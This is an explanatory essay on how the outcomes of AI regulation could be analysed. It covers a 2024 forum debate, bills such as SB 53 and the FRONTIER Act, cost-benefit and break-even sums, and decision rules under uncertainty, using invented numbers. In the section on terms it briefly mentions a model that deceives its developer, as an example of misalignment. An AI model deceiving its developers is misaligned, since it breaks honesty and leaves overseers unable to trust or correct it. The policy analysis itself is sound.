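# Can the outcomes of AI regulation be analysed honestly and in detail, and what would the analysis need to include?

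## What would an honest analysis of AI regulation have to answer?

AI regulation is the set of laws and official orders that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with everyday matters such as privacy, hiring or copyright. A newer branch deals with the most capable general-purpose systems and the chance that they cause a disaster. California passed a law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the Californian law into practice, reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar ones. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

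People who fear an AI disaster disagree about whether AI regulation makes one less likely. Some think companies, if nobody stops them, will build something they cannot control. Others think governments would handle the technology worse, or that the biggest firms would shape the rules to their advantage.

### The exchange of April 2024

People who worry about AI tend to want governments to control it. Maxwell Tabarrok argued against this in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He reasoned that politicians answer to voters in their own country at the next election, while most of the harm from a global disaster would fall in other countries and after that election. Politicians also stand to gain from military uses of AI and from doing favours for well-organised groups. On this view, advocates of regulation need to give some reason to expect that governments would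 reliably improve matters, as well as pointing out that AI companies endanger the world.

The highest-scoring reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI. Kokotajlo wrote that advocates know regulation often misfires but want to try it anyway because they think a world without it is even more doomed. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that he had seen little writing by advocates on how regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the interests of the firms it governs, might increase the danger. There was some writing from the other side. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post from the year before, contains four short stories of rules that go wrong. A commenter called Orpheus16 answered that nearly everyone they spoke to in AI policy had thought about capture. Ngo didn't dispute this, but wanted papers,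 posts or talks that went beyond brainstorming.

Kokotajlo's view was closer to Ngo's than it first seemed. Kokotajlo recalled telling Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome, and did not want more AI regulation of just any kind. Kokotajlo then asked Ngo which regulations that people seriously advocated had a significant chance of causing the disaster they were meant to prevent. Ngo did not answer that question in the thread.

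Another reader, Amalthea, had downvoted Tabarrok's post as "mostly ideological" but liked Tabarrok's later replies more. Seth Herd defended the post while disagreeing with most of it. Herd suspected that regulation might make things worse, but asked for a better analysis of its potential outcomes because a list of the ways governments are bad was not detailed enough to help.

That request also applies to the other side. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for strict federal oversight, has many specific parts, but it answers people who doubt that the government can do the job by saying that they have lost faith and that the real question is one of courage. This gives doubtful readers no reason to change their minds.

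### The terms

Some of the trouble in 2024 came from terminology. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, which laws define with numerical thresholds. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly adds that the harm must come from a single incident. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as that minimum. A rule could therefore reduce the harms in the statute and do nothing about extinction, so an analyst has to say which of the two they are studying. Herd similarly told Tabarrok that most LessWrong readers care chiefly about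 the literal end of humanity, and that the surveillance and propaganda in the post were minor worries by comparison.

Misuse is harm from people who use AI as a tool, and misalignment is harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. A rule may reduce one without reducing the other. For example, tight security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) keeps the model from thieves who would misuse it, but does little about a model that deceives its developer.

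Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, which the commenters called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last weeks or months, and a slow one would last years. Both ideas affected the argument about government regulation. Kokotajlo wondered whether Tabarrok thought AGI was a decade or more away, in which case the lack of rules would look much less alarming. Herd's biggest fear about regulation was that it might change who was leading the race to AGI, since the leaders at the time seemed fairly well-intentioned. Herd added that a slow takeoff would weaken this point, because several developers would have AGI at once and the intentions of any one of them would matter less.

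A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, so laws usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them, commonly with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies are large enough to face the full duties under SB 53.

### The kinds of rule

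In the 2024 thread Orpheus16 pointed out, for readers new to AI policy, that serious people were proposing many rules that fall between almost no regulation and a complete pause. The main kinds of rule are these:

- Disclosure makes developers publish how they assess and limit the dangers of their models.
- Incident reporting makes them tell an agency when something goes wrong, such as the theft of a model.
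- Audits bring in outsiders to check what a developer has done.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an official approves it.
- Liability makes developers pay for harm that they had a duty to prevent.
- Compute thresholds settle which models and companies a rule covers.
- Export controls limit the sale of advanced chips, or of AI models, to other countries.
- A moratorium stops an activity altogether for a time.

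Most of these have a current example. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure and reporting law, and Ziosi and colleagues explain that part of its purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks on which lawmakers can base later rules. Some of the law's benefit therefore depends on what later lawmakers do with that evidence, which complicates any analysis. A bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is close to licensing. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that mixed approaches. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would place a duty of care, the usual ground for liability,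 on developers and would also let the government block a release.

In this debate, "moratorium" can mean either a halt to the development of advanced AI or a freeze on state AI laws, so someone who is "for a moratorium" could want the strictest rule on the list or hardly any rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike out a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

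### A named rule and a named baseline

David Mathers, who replied to Tabarrok on another forum, said that the amount of government is not a single quantity. A state can leave AI companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so fear of that spending is a weak reason to oppose limits on the companies.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, supports Mathers's point. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo yearly audits. The very largest would also have to retain a government-licensed verification body. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. But the bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those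 grounds, and it would stop states from adding their own duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports. Because the bill would increase some government powers and cut others, an analyst would have to specify which clause they mean before judging whether "more regulation" is good or bad.

Some of the general worries can be checked against the text of a bill. Tabarrok feared that governments would restrain companies and leave their own militaries free. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives that fear some basis, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from lawful federal activity. Mathers's counter-argument was that a rule that slows commercial research also slows the military, which draws on the same science. Whether that holds for the FRONTIER Act depends on how much audits and reports would slow research, which is a question of fact.

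A commenter called tlevin made the same complaint, arguing that Tabarrok's post had shown, at best, that governments will regulate AI badly by default, and that it does not follow that pressing for a particular rule does harm. Tabarrok replied that particular rules also backfire, and that campaigns for them feed a general fear of AI which other groups use for their own ends. He may be right, but his claim depends on how often these things happen, and the post's one example of a law that backfired cannot show that.

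An analysis also has to compare the rule with a baseline, which is what would happen without it. The rule's effect is the difference between the two. Mjreard, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, illustrated this with German spending on solar research in the early 2000s. Its advocates were choosing between Germany's flawed energy policy with a bet on solar power and the same policy without one, rather than between that policy and none. Mjreard thought that, compared with the flawed policy alone, they had done a great deal of good. Tabarrok conceded that the point was fair but warned that even narrow advocacy carries risks.

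Analysts who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts on a law if they compare it with different baselines. An earlier draft by the House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would give developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened someone's life. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California has the same deadlines, while New York and Illinois generally allow 72 hours. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. Compared with having no reporting law, the draft is a gain for safety. Its reporting deadlines change little compared with California's law, and they make most reports slower compared with New York's.

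The baseline, meaning what would have happened without the law, is also partly a forecast. According to Brookings, frontier AI governance before SB 53 rested largely on voluntary commitments by the companies. To measure what the law achieves, an analyst has to guess how many of those commitments the companies would have kept without it.

The same discipline applies to the most drastic rule on the list, a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the treaty as a decision for several heads of government at once, and describes the consequences of a mistake in either direction. It gives human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign, while countries that wrongly halt lose the benefits of frontier AI and may fall behind any country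 that stays out or cheats. This is a good start, but much is still missing, because the leaders also need to know how likely each mistake is before they can judge which one to risk.

### Three things an analysis could deliver

Even when the rule and the baseline are fixed, people may want different things from an analysis, and the later sections test which of these are achievable. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose that a licensing rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it worked as intended, but raise it by 1 point if the industry captured the rule. A disclosure rule would cut the chance by 1 point if it worked and raise it by a quarter of a point if captured. Let *q* be the chance of capture, assumed for simplicity to be the same for both rules. The expected cut in risk, in percentage points, is then 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*, for licensing,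 and (1 − *q*) − 0.25*q*, or 1 − 1.25*q*, for disclosure.

| Chance of capture | Licensing | Disclosure | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The most ambitious analysis would produce a single figure for net benefit. An analyst who settles on a 50% chance of capture gets a cut of half a point from licensing, and can then put a value on that cut and subtract the cost of the rule. American agencies are supposed to do roughly this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes a duty to quantify costs and benefits as far as feasible, for both the proposed rule and reasonable alternatives.

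The FRONTIER Act would put a test of this type into AI law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk when the expected benefits of its model outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each. The definition includes no method for comparing the two, and organisations applying to become verifiers would have to propose their own. They would have very little to build on, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved questions how to make these trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

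A ranking of policies that holds across the disputed assumptions would be less precise and perhaps easier to get. In the table, someone who puts the chance of capture at 20% and someone who puts it at 70% disagree about whether licensing is better than disclosure, or even better than no rule. But both should prefer disclosure to no rule, as should anyone who puts the chance of capture below 80%. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that sound governance cannot depend on a single forecast of how far the technology will advance by 2030. However, such a ranking holds only for the range of views the analyst includes. For someone who thinks capture is 90% likely, disclosure is also worse than no rule.

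The least ambitious analysis would state which assumptions each conclusion needs. In the example, licensing beats disclosure if the chance of capture is below about 57%, and beats no rule if it is below about 67%. People can accept both statements without agreeing on the chance itself. Kokotajlo and Ngo could have done so in 2024 and then argued about how often industries capture their regulators, on which other fields have some evidence. The other numbers in the example are just as open to challenge, so a real analysis would contain many such thresholds, and some would depend on quantities that nobody knows how to estimate. Legislators would still have to choose values for those quantities to decide how to vote.

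## Where does standard cost-benefit analysis break down for AI risk?

Governments estimate the net benefit of a rule through a regulatory impact analysis, in which officials describe a problem, list ways of dealing with it, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. American federal agencies follow Circular A-4, instructions issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) reports that the government withdrew the new version in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text, which is now in force.

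In *Rules for Robots*, the economist Broughel wants lawmakers to apply this routine to AI. He works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and suspects that many proposed AI rules would fail the test. Only some of the steps work for AI.

### The steps, applied to AI

If an American agency wanted to make developers pay for outside audits of their frontier models, at a total cost of $10 billion, its analysts would first need evidence of a problem. Broughel expects them to show that the problem is real, and that it is severe or systemic rather than a handful of anecdotes. They can't count extinctions the way a road-safety agency counts crashes, so they would have to rely on experiments, near misses and arguments about future systems. Broughel would accept legal restrictions on AI software that was likely to give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens, so he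 does not apply this step in its strictest form, which would stop an agency from ever acting before the first disaster.

The analysts would next have to set a baseline by estimating the chance of a catastrophe without the audits, which is hard, and then compare the audits with other ways to lower that chance. Broughel complains that agencies often analyse only the option they have already chosen. He lists nine options for self-driving cars, from doing nothing to a federal database of accidents, and only one of them is compulsory testing before release. Drawing up such a list is no harder for frontier AI than for cars.

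After estimating costs and benefits, the analysts would discount them, counting later benefits for less. At a rate *r*, a dollar of benefit in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars today. The default rate in the 2003 circular is 7% a year, though agencies may sometimes use a lower one. The withdrawn version used 2%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. If the audits prevented a disaster 50 years from now, each dollar of benefit would count for about 3 cents at 7% and 37 cents at 2%. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, warns that discounting can make preventing a distant catastrophe look almost worthless. But for a disaster five years away, the figures are 71 cents and 91 cents, so people with short timelines have little reason to argue about the discount rate.

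The choice of whose lives to count matters more. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Tabarrok complained in 2024 that politicians neglect harm in other countries, and an agency that follows the circular also leaves that harm out of its headline figure. Finally, the analysts would run sensitivity tests, changing their assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

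This sequence starts only when an agency proposes a rule. Livermore points out that a decision to do nothing gets no such analysis, although he thinks inaction is far more likely than rash action to make catastrophes worse. He proposes that the White House office that checks agencies' analyses also look for neglected catastrophic risks and worthwhile ways to reduce them. Broughel wants Congress to go through the same steps before it legislates, which would cover bills like the FRONTIER Act.

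### What the Europeans counted

The European Commission followed a similar procedure before it proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in April 2021. It took its estimates of compliance costs from a report it had commissioned, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The law's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, so the total cost depends on how many systems fall into that class. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the study, explains that the researchers assumed 10% of AI systems would. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

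Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation estimated much higher costs in ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021). According to Tech Monitor, the Commission understood him to be claiming that compliance would cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025, and replied that he had greatly overstated the cost. CEPS objected that Mueller seemed to have used an upper bound that covered all AI systems, ten times the share that the study assumed. Mueller answered in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depended on what that share would be. He had also included the cost of quality-management systems, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most AI companies already had such systems.

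Nobody knew what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quoted the study's own statement that the share was unknown. If costs rise in proportion to the share, an increase from 5% to 15% triples the total cost. But this uncertainty is ordinary, because anyone can count the high-risk systems once the law is in force.

More seriously, the study covered only the total cost of compliance, as the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes. The study did not estimate the harm that the law might prevent, so it included no value for a catastrophe. However accurate its cost figures were, legislators could not have used them to judge whether the law was worth the money.

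### A price for extinction

American agencies weigh such costs against benefits using the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent an average of one death.

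US departments put different values on a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The health department uses $13.6 million in 2024 dollars, according to Kearsley (2025), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*. The Environmental Protection Agency used about $11.7 million until it stopped putting a money value on lives saved by rules on fine particles and ozone, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis. When an agency leaves an uncertain benefit out of a sum, it in effect values that benefit at zero, and an analyst who declined to estimate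 catastrophic AI risk would in effect count that risk as zero too.

An analyst who cannot estimate the benefit can work backwards from the cost. Break-even analysis means calculating how large a benefit must be for a rule to repay its cost. Take a round $13 million a life, slightly below the figures for transport and health, and an American population of 340 million. Everyone in the country is then worth $4.42 quadrillion. The audit rule repays its $10 billion if it cuts the chance of national extinction by at least

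$10 billion ÷ $4.42 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000023,

or about 1 in 440,000. With the transport department's figure the answer is about 1 in 480,000, so it hardly matters which department is right. It matters more whether foreigners count. If everyone in the world has the same value, the answer falls to about 1 in 11 million.

Nobody could ever pay the total of $4.42 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year, but the calculation needs only the price of a small change in risk. The audits would cost about $29 per American, and the $13 million figure implies that each American would pay $13 for every one-in-a-million cut in their own chance of dying. The total is too low in another respect because, as Livermore points out, it counts only people alive now and leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

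Break-even analysis makes the question easier to argue about because it doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk. For someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, the audits break even if they remove about one part in 4,400 of that risk, which looks like a very low threshold.

### Rules that add risk

The bar is misleading because a rule can also add risk. Suppose the audits cut extinction risk by 3 in a million by catching dangerous models, but raise it by 2 in a million by slowing careful developers and letting a careless one get ahead. The net reduction of 1 in a million is worth $4.4 billion, so the rule fails the cost-benefit test. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

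| Risk removed (per million) | Risk added (per million) | Value of the net change | After the $10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +$13.3 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| 3 | 2 | +$4.4 billion | −$5.6 billion |
| 3 | 4 | −$4.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| 300 | 200 | +$442 billion | +$432 billion |
| 300 | 400 | −$442 billion | −$452 billion |

In the second row, the compliance cost determines the verdict. In the last two, it makes almost no difference, and the verdict depends on whether the audits remove more risk than they add. The people who fear AI most are likely to be in those last two rows. If the chance of extinction is 5%, a rule that raises or lowers it by one part in a thousand does about $220 billion of harm or good, so these people gain little by arguing over whether the audits cost $5 billion or $20 billion.

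Even a properly done sensitivity test doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst is subtracting one guess from another. Suppose the best guesses are 3 and 2 in a million, and either could be ten times too high or too low. The net change is then worth anything from a loss of $87 billion to a gain of $132 billion, so the analyst still doesn't know whether the audits make people safer.

Broughel recommends risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks that a rule reduces with those it increases. His main example for AI is a pause or ban, which might hold back well-intentioned developers and give the upper hand to rogue states or terrorists. This could happen, and an honest analysis has to include it. He also argues that the default should be "resilience", by which he means relying on markets and the wealth they create to cope with whatever goes wrong. In support, he lists eight scenarios.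 Resilience is the best choice in four of them, and he leaves the question open in the other four. But the four that favour resilience assume either that AGI is impossible or harmless, or that no policy can achieve the desired outcome, so prevention could not have been the best choice in any of them. He also doesn't say how likely each scenario is, so the count doesn't show that resilience is the better default.

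Broughel also expects hasty regulation to make the United States fall behind China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects this reasoning and argues that a race without safety rules endangers everyone in it. They disagree about how rival countries and companies would respond to a rule, and general arguments cannot settle that.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, question whether there has to be a trade-off. They think some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and they want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because a policy that slows nobody down gives up little of AI's benefit and cannot let a less careful developer take the lead. Such a policy might still add risk in other ways, and supporters of a particular policy would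 have to show that it slows nobody down.

### Pascal's mugging

Broughel also worries that when the stakes are very large, a simple cost-benefit sum can mislead people into spending vast amounts on phantom risks. He borrows the term "Pascal's mugging" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the argument that any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the remotest chance of the end of humanity. He would rather ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the solution works.

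The break-even calculation partly addresses this problem, because putting a finite value on each life limits what a small cut in risk can justify. A rule that reduced the chance of national extinction by one in a billion would be worth $4.4 million, so it would fail badly if it cost $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley take a similar approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also think standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

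Part of the worry remains. At the break-even point, the audits prevent about 770 expected deaths. An air pollution rule with the same figure would save roughly 770 people, while the audits would almost certainly save nobody but have a 1 in 440,000 chance of saving everybody. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two rules as equally good, but someone could reasonably prefer the air pollution rule. Others would prefer the audits because they think extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

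Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains that the comparison with a mugging depends on how much an action changes the probability of disaster. People who worry about AI often reply that the danger is not remote, but this does not defeat the comparison, because a disaster can be very likely while a given action has almost no effect on its probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% still has to show that the audits would lower it. Broughel's demand for evidence that the solution works is reasonable on this point, although "proof" is too much to ask of any policy that nobody has tried.

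### Missing probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability for what the rule does, and for AI there is none that most experts accept. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh, in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), agreed that this makes expected values hard to use for extinction. But he thought economists would give up a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss if they dropped cost-benefit analysis altogether.

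In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) finds that the 2003 circular offers very little help to an agency in this position. Officials may present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is, add any information that helps to show which is most likely, and consider doing more research before making the rule. They get no guidance on how to build or use the scenarios. Farber fears that a desire for rigour leads agencies to give catastrophes little attention in the analysis, even though these may matter far more than everything the agency can measure. His complaint still applies because the 2003 text is back in force.

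Farber writes about deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work or on how to value the outcomes. His main example is climate change, which scientists have modelled for decades. Even so, the United Nations' climate panel found that estimates of the economic damage varied too widely for it to identify a robust range. Analysts of AI have much less to work with. Farber also thinks that when two models give completely different answers, the most likely explanation is that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may lie outside both. If one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another at 50%, averaging their estimates does not make up for that lack of understanding.

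He asks only that agencies explain which methods they used and why, much as in environmental impact statements, and that they consider formal techniques, such as weighing the best case against the worst or testing a policy in many possible futures. He prefers these techniques to unaided judgement because officials have no experience of catastrophes to base their intuitions on.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, similarly argue that AI rules are a poor fit for standard cost-benefit analysis because the costs and benefits are uncertain and near-existential harm is possible. They consider break-even analysis as one alternative, and also suggest better qualitative reasoning and a standard measure of regulatory risk. Overall, they advise policymakers to err on the side of caution.

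That advice is hard to follow when the rule itself might be dangerous. Someone who is cautious about AI companies would order the audits, but someone who is cautious about side effects would wait. Broughel makes the same objection to precaution in general, using the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European caution about genetic modification kept it off the market for as much as ten years. Gibson and Tang also want governments to monitor their rules and to delay, expand, revise or abandon them as evidence comes in. This advice is more reliable because it helps whether the first guess was too strict or too lax, as long as there is time to correct the mistake.

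## How can policies be compared when the probabilities are disputed?

A roulette player faces risk, because they can list the possible outcomes and know the probability of each. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes argued separately that for many decisions nobody can work out the probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. He doubts, for example, that anyone has good grounds for putting the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

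Deep uncertainty, the term Farber applied to climate change, covers disagreement about probabilities, about how things work, and about how to value the outcomes. All three affect AI regulation. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, what a licensing agency would do in practice, and how much medical progress to give up for more safety.

Some economists think the distinction between risk and uncertainty is useless. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they had a probability for every event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, yet can still face real uncertainty. He concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. More often the uncertainty is "bounded". For example, experts might agree that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5% but have no idea where in that range it lies. Break-even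 analysis can be enough in such cases, but Sunstein accepts that it fails when the costs and the benefits could both be anything from zero to enormous. Disagreement about AI is roughly that wide.

### Three policies in three futures

An invented example shows what analysts can do without agreed probabilities. Suppose a legislature is choosing between no new rule, a law on reporting and audits, and a licensing law. In future A, the hazard from advanced AI is low. In future B, the hazard is high and the regulator is competent. In future C, the hazard is high and the industry captures or evades any rule. Each policy gets a score out of 100 in each future, which combines safety, the benefits of AI and the cost of the rule.

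| Policy | A: low hazard | B: high hazard, competent regulator | C: high hazard, captured or evaded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Reporting and audits | 95 | 55 | 45 |
| Licensing | 70 | 80 | 20 |

Licensing does so badly in C because, for example, a captured agency might approve dangerous models and so make them look safe.

An analyst can first discard any policy that is dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. The economist Manski writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theorists agree on this step. None of the three policies here is dominated, so the legislature has to give something up whichever it chooses. Manski adds that anyone choosing among undominated policies without knowing which future is the true one can defend the choice as reasonable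 but can't prove that it is optimal.

People who have probabilities in mind can calculate a policy's expected score by multiplying its score in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. The table shows the expected scores for three views of the probabilities.

| View | Chances of A, B and C | No new rule | Reporting and audits | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is probably safe | 80%, 10%, 10% | 88 | 86 | 66 |
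| AI is probably dangerous and regulators are capable | 20%, 60%, 20% | 52 | 61 | 66 |
| AI is probably dangerous and regulators are weak | 20%, 20%, 60% | 52 | 57 | 42 |

Each view leads to a different policy, although two of them include the same 80% chance of a high hazard. Licensing scores 25 points more than reporting in B and 25 points less in A and C, so it has the higher expected score only if B is more likely than not. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of a high hazard should prefer licensing only if they think the regulator would have more than a 62.5% chance of being competent when faced with that hazard. Anyone who puts the chance of a high hazard below 50% should prefer reporting, however much they trust the regulator.

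Exact probabilities are often unnecessary. Someone who can say only that the chance of B is between 10% and 40% can still reject licensing, because reporting has the higher expected score throughout that range. They couldn't reject licensing if their range were 30% to 70%. Reporting also has a higher expected score than no new rule, unless A is more likely than B by over 50 percentage points.

These calculations show what people must disagree about to reach different verdicts, but not which policy is right. If two people accept the scores but disagree about whether licensing is better than reporting, one must put the probability of future B above 50% and the other below it. If both are already sure that the hazard is high, only evidence about regulators can resolve their disagreement. If they don't accept the scores, they can find out which score they disagree about and whether changing it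 would change the verdict.

### Maximin and minimax regret

People who won't commit even to a range of probabilities could use maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores are 40 for no new rule, 45 for reporting and 20 for licensing, so they would choose reporting.

Another method is minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any of the policies would get there. In B, for instance, the best available score is 80, so reporting has a regret of 25. Someone using this method picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

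| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Reporting and audits | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Licensing | 30 | 0 | 25 | 30 |

Reporting comes out best again, but the two methods can give different answers. Suppose reporting scores only 35 in C, perhaps because companies file misleading reports that reassure everyone. Its worst score is then below 40, the worst score for no new rule, so people who use maximin would switch to no new rule. People who use minimax regret would stay with reporting, because its largest regret is still 25, compared with 40 for no new rule. By switching, the maximin users would give up 15 points in B to gain 5 in C.

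Researchers have used minimax regret on real policy questions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy, where experts dispute how to model the link between the climate and the economy. The researchers took 100 versions of a climate-economy model, worked out the best policy for each, and then identified the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Taking the dispute into account led them to a policy that cuts emissions faster.

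Minimax regret can also favour a mixture of policies. Manski shows that a health planner who cannot tell which of two treatments is better can reduce the largest regret by giving each treatment to some of the patients. In the original AI example, a legislature that licensed 40% of frontier models and put the rest under reporting would cut the largest regret from 25 to 15, provided that the mixture's score was the weighted average of the two policies' scores. It probably wouldn't be, because a single dangerous model that escaped licensing could harm everyone, whereas Manski's example assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect the others.

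### Precaution and the worst case

Maximin resembles the precautionary principle, which holds that governments need not wait for proof before acting against a danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European court that interpreted the principle as a requirement to put health, safety and the environment before economic interests. On this basis, the paper argues that governments would be justified in regulating existential risk from AI even without conclusive evidence.

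The philosopher John Rawls argued that maximin makes sense when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains above the minimum they can be sure of, and when the options they reject could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for regulation and added that the threat must be realistic. AI may well meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. But most people care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine or living standards, so it is hard to argue that they would lose little by giving up those gains.

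Sunstein makes three objections to eliminating the worst case whatever else is at stake:

- Doing so may impose high costs and risks.
- It may remove large benefits, or even "miracles".
- It may create new risks that are themselves uncertain.

In the example, licensing scores 70 in A, while having no new rule scores 100, because licensing loses some benefits and has costs. The new risks appear in C, where licensing makes a dangerous situation worse. Advice to eliminate the worst case, like general advice to be cautious, is little help when both regulating and not regulating could lead to a catastrophe.

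Sunstein thinks maximin is sometimes reasonable. He rejects the common objection that it makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk, because the objection assumes the probabilities are known. He would ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what people would lose by avoiding it. In the version of the example where reporting scores 35 in C, someone who thinks 5 points in the worst case matter little should still choose reporting, but someone for whom those points represent a higher chance of extinction might reasonably refuse. This test needs scores that measure how much worse one outcome is than another, not just a ranking from best to worst. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he includes AI among his examples.

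In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) starts from the same distinction between risk and uncertainty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Howell argues that risk-management rules cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns, so governments should concentrate on redress, perhaps through insurance. Redress is sensible for harms that victims can recover from, but it would be impossible after human extinction. The case for redress over precaution therefore depends on how bad the worst harm could be, even if everything else is uncertain.

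### Robust decision making

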